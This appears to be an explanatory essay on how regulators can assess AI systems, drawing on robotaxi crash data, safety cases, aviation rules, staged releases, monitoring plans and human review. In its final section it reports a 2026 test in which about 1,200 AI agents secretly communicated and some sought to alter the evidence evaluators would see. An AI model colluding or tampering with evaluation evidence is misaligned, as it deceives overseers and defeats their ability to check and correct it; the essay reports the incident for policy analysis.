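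Letting manufacturers choose the method suits a technology that is still changing, but they will be tempted to define a competent driver as one who reacts rather slowly, because that standard is easier to meet. Approval authorities could also accept different definitions of a competent driver for similar cars. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the UN rules should be seen as a beginning and not as "definitive validation of this technology".

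### Why the UN rules ask for several kinds of evidence

The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from the road than on strict pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Each kind of evidence has gaps that another can partly fill. The BRAKE Report's *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for Vehicle Type Approval (3 of 3)* explains the purpose of the simulations, track tests and road drives. For a child who runs out from behind a parked van, the evidence might look like this:

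| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of safety management | Whether the company looks for such hazards and acts on warnings | How the car behaves |
| Simulation | Thousands of combinations of speed, distance and light | Anything the simulator gets wrong, such as glare on a wet road |
| Track test | Whether a real car brakes for a dummy, as the simulator predicted | Most of the combinations, because each takes time to set up |
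| Road test | How the car copes with traffic that nobody scripted, and whether the company has tuned it to the official tests | The child, who may never run out during the test |
| Reports from cars in use | Near misses and crashes across the whole fleet | Events that the company fails to detect or report |

Reporting is weak if the regulator depends on the company's honesty. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the company had initially left out the dragging when it described the crash. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. Regulators therefore need access to the vehicle's records, which the UN rules require cars to store.

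A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a robotaxi is at least as safe as a careful driver on Phoenix streets in dry weather. To support this, the company would claim that the car detects pedestrians in time, brakes correctly, and stops safely when a sensor fails. Each claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. If a reviewer finds that all the pedestrian tests took place in daylight, they can see which claims are no longer supported.

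Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn against resting much of that argument on the AI. Engineers normally justify very low failure rates partly by understanding how a system works, which they can't do for a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby would surround the model with simpler "guards" that catch its mistakes, much as a payment limit restrains a bank's AI agent. This is harder for a car, because a guard that stops it from hitting pedestrians has to recognise them, which also takes AI. They suggest using several different methods of detection and defining narrow operating conditions, so that less depends on any one model.

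Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A company that writes its own safety case also has a reason to look for supporting evidence and overlook problems. Regulators could require each case to include the best evidence against it, and pay someone outside the company to look for more.

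### How do Waymo's crashes compare?

Waymo has the best data for comparing automated cars with human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, covered four cities from 2021 to 2024. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the researchers judged 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars serious enough that police would probably have recorded them. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

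| Comparison | Miles driven by Waymo | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crashes with any injury | 271 million | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo, serious or fatal injury | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| IIHS, crashes police would record | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but treat the human crash rate as exact. None of the intervals comes close to zero, so the dispute is mainly over the human rate.

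Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that police never hear about. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Local figures vary more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, based on a small sample. Waymo's own data through March 2026 show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The gap between the two San Francisco figures is probably partly because Waymo counted only crashes with injuries, covered a later period, and gave more weight to the dangerous parts of the city where its cars often drive. A regulator that saw only the 35% figure would get a very different impression of Waymo's safety in San Francisco from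 one that saw only the 90% figure.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people could be injured. Like Waymo's own comparison, the IIHS study left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. Comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars is stricter, since many of them brake automatically. This made little difference in an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

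None of these comparisons measures a "careful and competent" driver directly. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger, but says nobody can count the miles such people drive, because real drivers pay attention only some of the time. Still, a careful driver would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to beat Waymo's. That seems unlikely, particularly because the count includes crashes that other people cause. So there is good, though indirect, evidence that Waymo meets the British standard on the streets where it operates. This evidence does not apply to other companies. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise or Zoox because it had no mileage figures.

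Another way to work around missing mileage is to compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. If junction collisions make up a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars may be relatively good at junctions. But its cars could still crash twice as often as human drivers overall, so regulators should require every operator to report its miles.

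### Why aviation asks for more

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving more cautiously. In November 2025 it published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI and asked for comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their supervision, but not more autonomous systems. Developers would have to define the operating conditions, show that the training data covers them, check what the model has learned and study how pilots or controllers use its output. A second proposal was to apply this general framework to particular parts of aviation.

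An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, and commercial flying is already so safe that AI has little room to improve it. Wrongly approving an AI pilot would therefore do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. On the roads, however, human drivers kill so many people that wrongly refusing automated driving would also do great harm. It makes sense for the UN to allow fully automated driving based on a comparison with human drivers while EASA starts with AI that assists people, even though both ask for similar kinds of evidence. The case for caution would be weaker for an AI tool that helps schedule aircraft maintenance if engineers could easily check its suggestions.

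### Releasing a system in stages

A regulator can let the size of each release depend on the evidence so far. Suppose a debt chatbot has given no harmful answers in 3,000 realistic tests, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. The FCA decides that it can tolerate ten harmful answers in the next stage. At the worst rate compatible with the tests, 10,000 conversations would produce ten, so the bank may hold 10,000. If reviewers check them all and find no harm, the bound falls and the next stage can be larger:

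| Clean conversations so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Size of the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 13,000 | about 0.023% | about 43,000 |
| 56,000 | about 0.0054% | about 187,000 |
| 243,000 | about 0.0012% | about 810,000 |

The tolerance is an average, so meeting it doesn't guarantee ten or fewer harmful answers. At a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, 10,000 conversations would produce more than ten harmful answers about 42% of the time. To have a 95% chance of staying within ten at that rate, the FCA would have to limit the first stage to about 6,200 conversations.

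Few chatbots would get through several stages without a failure. One with a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the original bound, would have a 14% chance of completing the first stage without a harmful answer. The plan therefore has to specify what happens after a failure. One harmful answer in the first stage would leave a bound of about 0.036%, and the next stage could still be about 27,000. But if the bank can continue after failures, each new look at the results gives it another chance to pass by luck. A simple correction for four planned looks is to divide the permitted 5% error by four, which loosens every bound. A plan that always stops at the first harmful answer doesn't need this correction, provided the bank can't start again and ignore the failed attempt.

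The calculation also assumes that reviewers detect every harmful answer. If they catch 80%, the bound after 13,000 clean conversations is about 0.029% and the next stage should be about 35,000 conversations. Marking the first 10,000 conversations by hand would cost about £300,000 on the earlier assumptions, and the next 43,000 about £1.3 million, so the bank would probably need AI to do most of the marking. Some harm takes months to appear. A repayment plan may look reasonable until the customer misses the third instalment, so a bank that started the next stage after a week would count that conversation as clean too early.

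Conditions must also stay the same between stages. If the first customers are volunteers with simple debts, their results are weak evidence of how the model will perform for people with five creditors and a court order. The bank should choose customers at random from those it intends to serve. If it updates the model, it should return to a smaller stage unless it can show that the old results still apply.

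Waymo's expansion to Atlanta shows that a regulator can judge common harms sooner than rare ones. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had over the same 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. It had no crashes with a serious injury or death, but human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.2, so even if Waymo were exactly as dangerous, it would have had none about 30% of the time. A regulator could reasonably use the injury figures to allow more cars in Atlanta while waiting for enough miles to judge the rarest crashes.

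Staging works only when people can tolerate a few failures. Bloomfield and Rushby think some "learning by doing" suits new technologies, but not systems whose failures would be irreversible or disastrous for society. For those systems, the tolerance is zero, so the formula allows no release.

### What a monitoring plan has to fix in advance

A firm that has not decided before release what would count as a problem can explain away almost any result afterwards. A monitoring plan should state what will be measured, what level will trigger an alarm, how quickly the monitoring would detect a change, and who can stop the system.

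The measure must account for how much people use the system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents involving self-driving cars with the miles driven in California. The monthly number of incidents rose very slightly while the rate per mile fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. Even the rate was unreliable, because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. A regulator should specify both what the firm must count and what it must divide that count by.

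For the debt chatbot, the bank might check a random 500 of its roughly 38,000 conversations each week. If 2% of replies are normally bad, it will find about ten. An alarm set at 19 bad replies would go off falsely less than once every two years. If an update doubled the rate to 4%, the alarm would take about a week and a half on average to go off, and customers would by then have received about 1,200 extra bad replies. If the rate rose only to 3%, detection would take more than five weeks, and customers would have received about 2,100. A small rise in the error rate can do more harm than a large one because it takes longer to notice. Checking more conversations or adding up results over several weeks would help, and the regulator should ask the bank to calculate the delay before approving the plan.

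The plan should also name someone who can switch off the chatbot at once, or return it to the previous version, without approval from managers whose bonuses depend on it. The regulator needs the same power in case that person doesn't act. Withdrawing a chatbot is easier if the bank still has enough human advisers to take the calls, so the plan should cover staffing too.

Crash monitoring in the United States is not yet at this level. The IIHS researchers had to read and classify crash descriptions by hand, which their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as fleets grow. They want national data on crashes and miles driven so that researchers can detect changes sooner.

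### Should a human approve every high-risk output?

Since no test can guarantee how a model will behave, Stanovsky and colleagues propose barring models from making decisions in high-risk uses without human approval. For low-risk uses, developers would list the ways the model can fail and warn users that these failures can't be fully prevented.

People are often poor at catching AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI but were sometimes deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those given advice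 with planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, while those given advice without planted errors scored 85%.

These experiments contained far more errors than a good system would make in real use, and reviewers may be even less alert when errors are rarer. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to intervene, was looking at her phone.

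Human review can still be worthwhile. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But the combination tended to help on tasks where people alone did better than the AI. In the Swedish screening trial, the radiologists who did better with AI were still reading the mammograms themselves rather than approving a finished answer.

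Having people approve every output would also be expensive. If a specialist spent ten minutes on each of the chatbot's two million conversations a year, the bank would need more than 200 full-time reviewers, who could give the advice themselves. If they caught half of the harmful answers, the failure rate would only halve. Some decisions, such as a car's decision to brake, leave no time for human approval. Regulators should therefore test reviewers like any other part of the system, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Review seems most useful for a small number of slow, serious decisions, such as refusing a mortgage, where the reviewer can reach her own view before she sees the AI's.

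### Wait for proof, or stop asking for permission?

Some people think regulators should wait for stronger evidence before they approve anything risky. Early failures can harm people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians near a robotaxi. Once companies can sell a product, they have less reason to collect evidence, and the product becomes harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it. One faulty update can also affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

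Others think regulators should stop requiring permission. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, Depp argues that no finite test can certify a system that keeps changing. His main example is a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, and some looked for ways to alter the evidence that evaluators would see. Outside investigators spent six days on site and reached only preliminary conclusions. Depp would instead use tests to find and correct faults throughout a system's life. Companies would publish assurance cases, which resemble safety cases, and customers, auditors, insurers and courts would challenge them. He also fears that licensing would protect large companies from small competitors, who can't spread the cost of compliance over billions in revenue,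 and that an official certificate could make it harder for injured people to sue.

Depp moves too quickly from the limits of approval to abolishing permission. He is right that approval can't settle whether a changing system is safe, and the worry about small companies is reasonable. But as he says himself, drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it, and that is useful. His alternative also depends on someone noticing the harm and having a reason to act. A hospital can negotiate audit rights with a supplier, but a woman who has missed two credit card payments can't, and she may never learn that the chatbot's advice was bad. Nor does a pedestrian have a contract with the robotaxi company.

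The two sides disagree more about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete than about testing. Proceeding in stages lets a regulator limit that risk without demanding proof that nobody can supply. This approach suits the debt chatbot and the robotaxi, because their failures can be counted and the regulator can halt their use. The argument for waiting is much stronger for the chest pain app, because its worst errors are hard to detect after release. That difficulty is also the weak point in the FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before sale. For low-risk tools such as the memo writer, a regulator could follow Depp's advice and not require permission.
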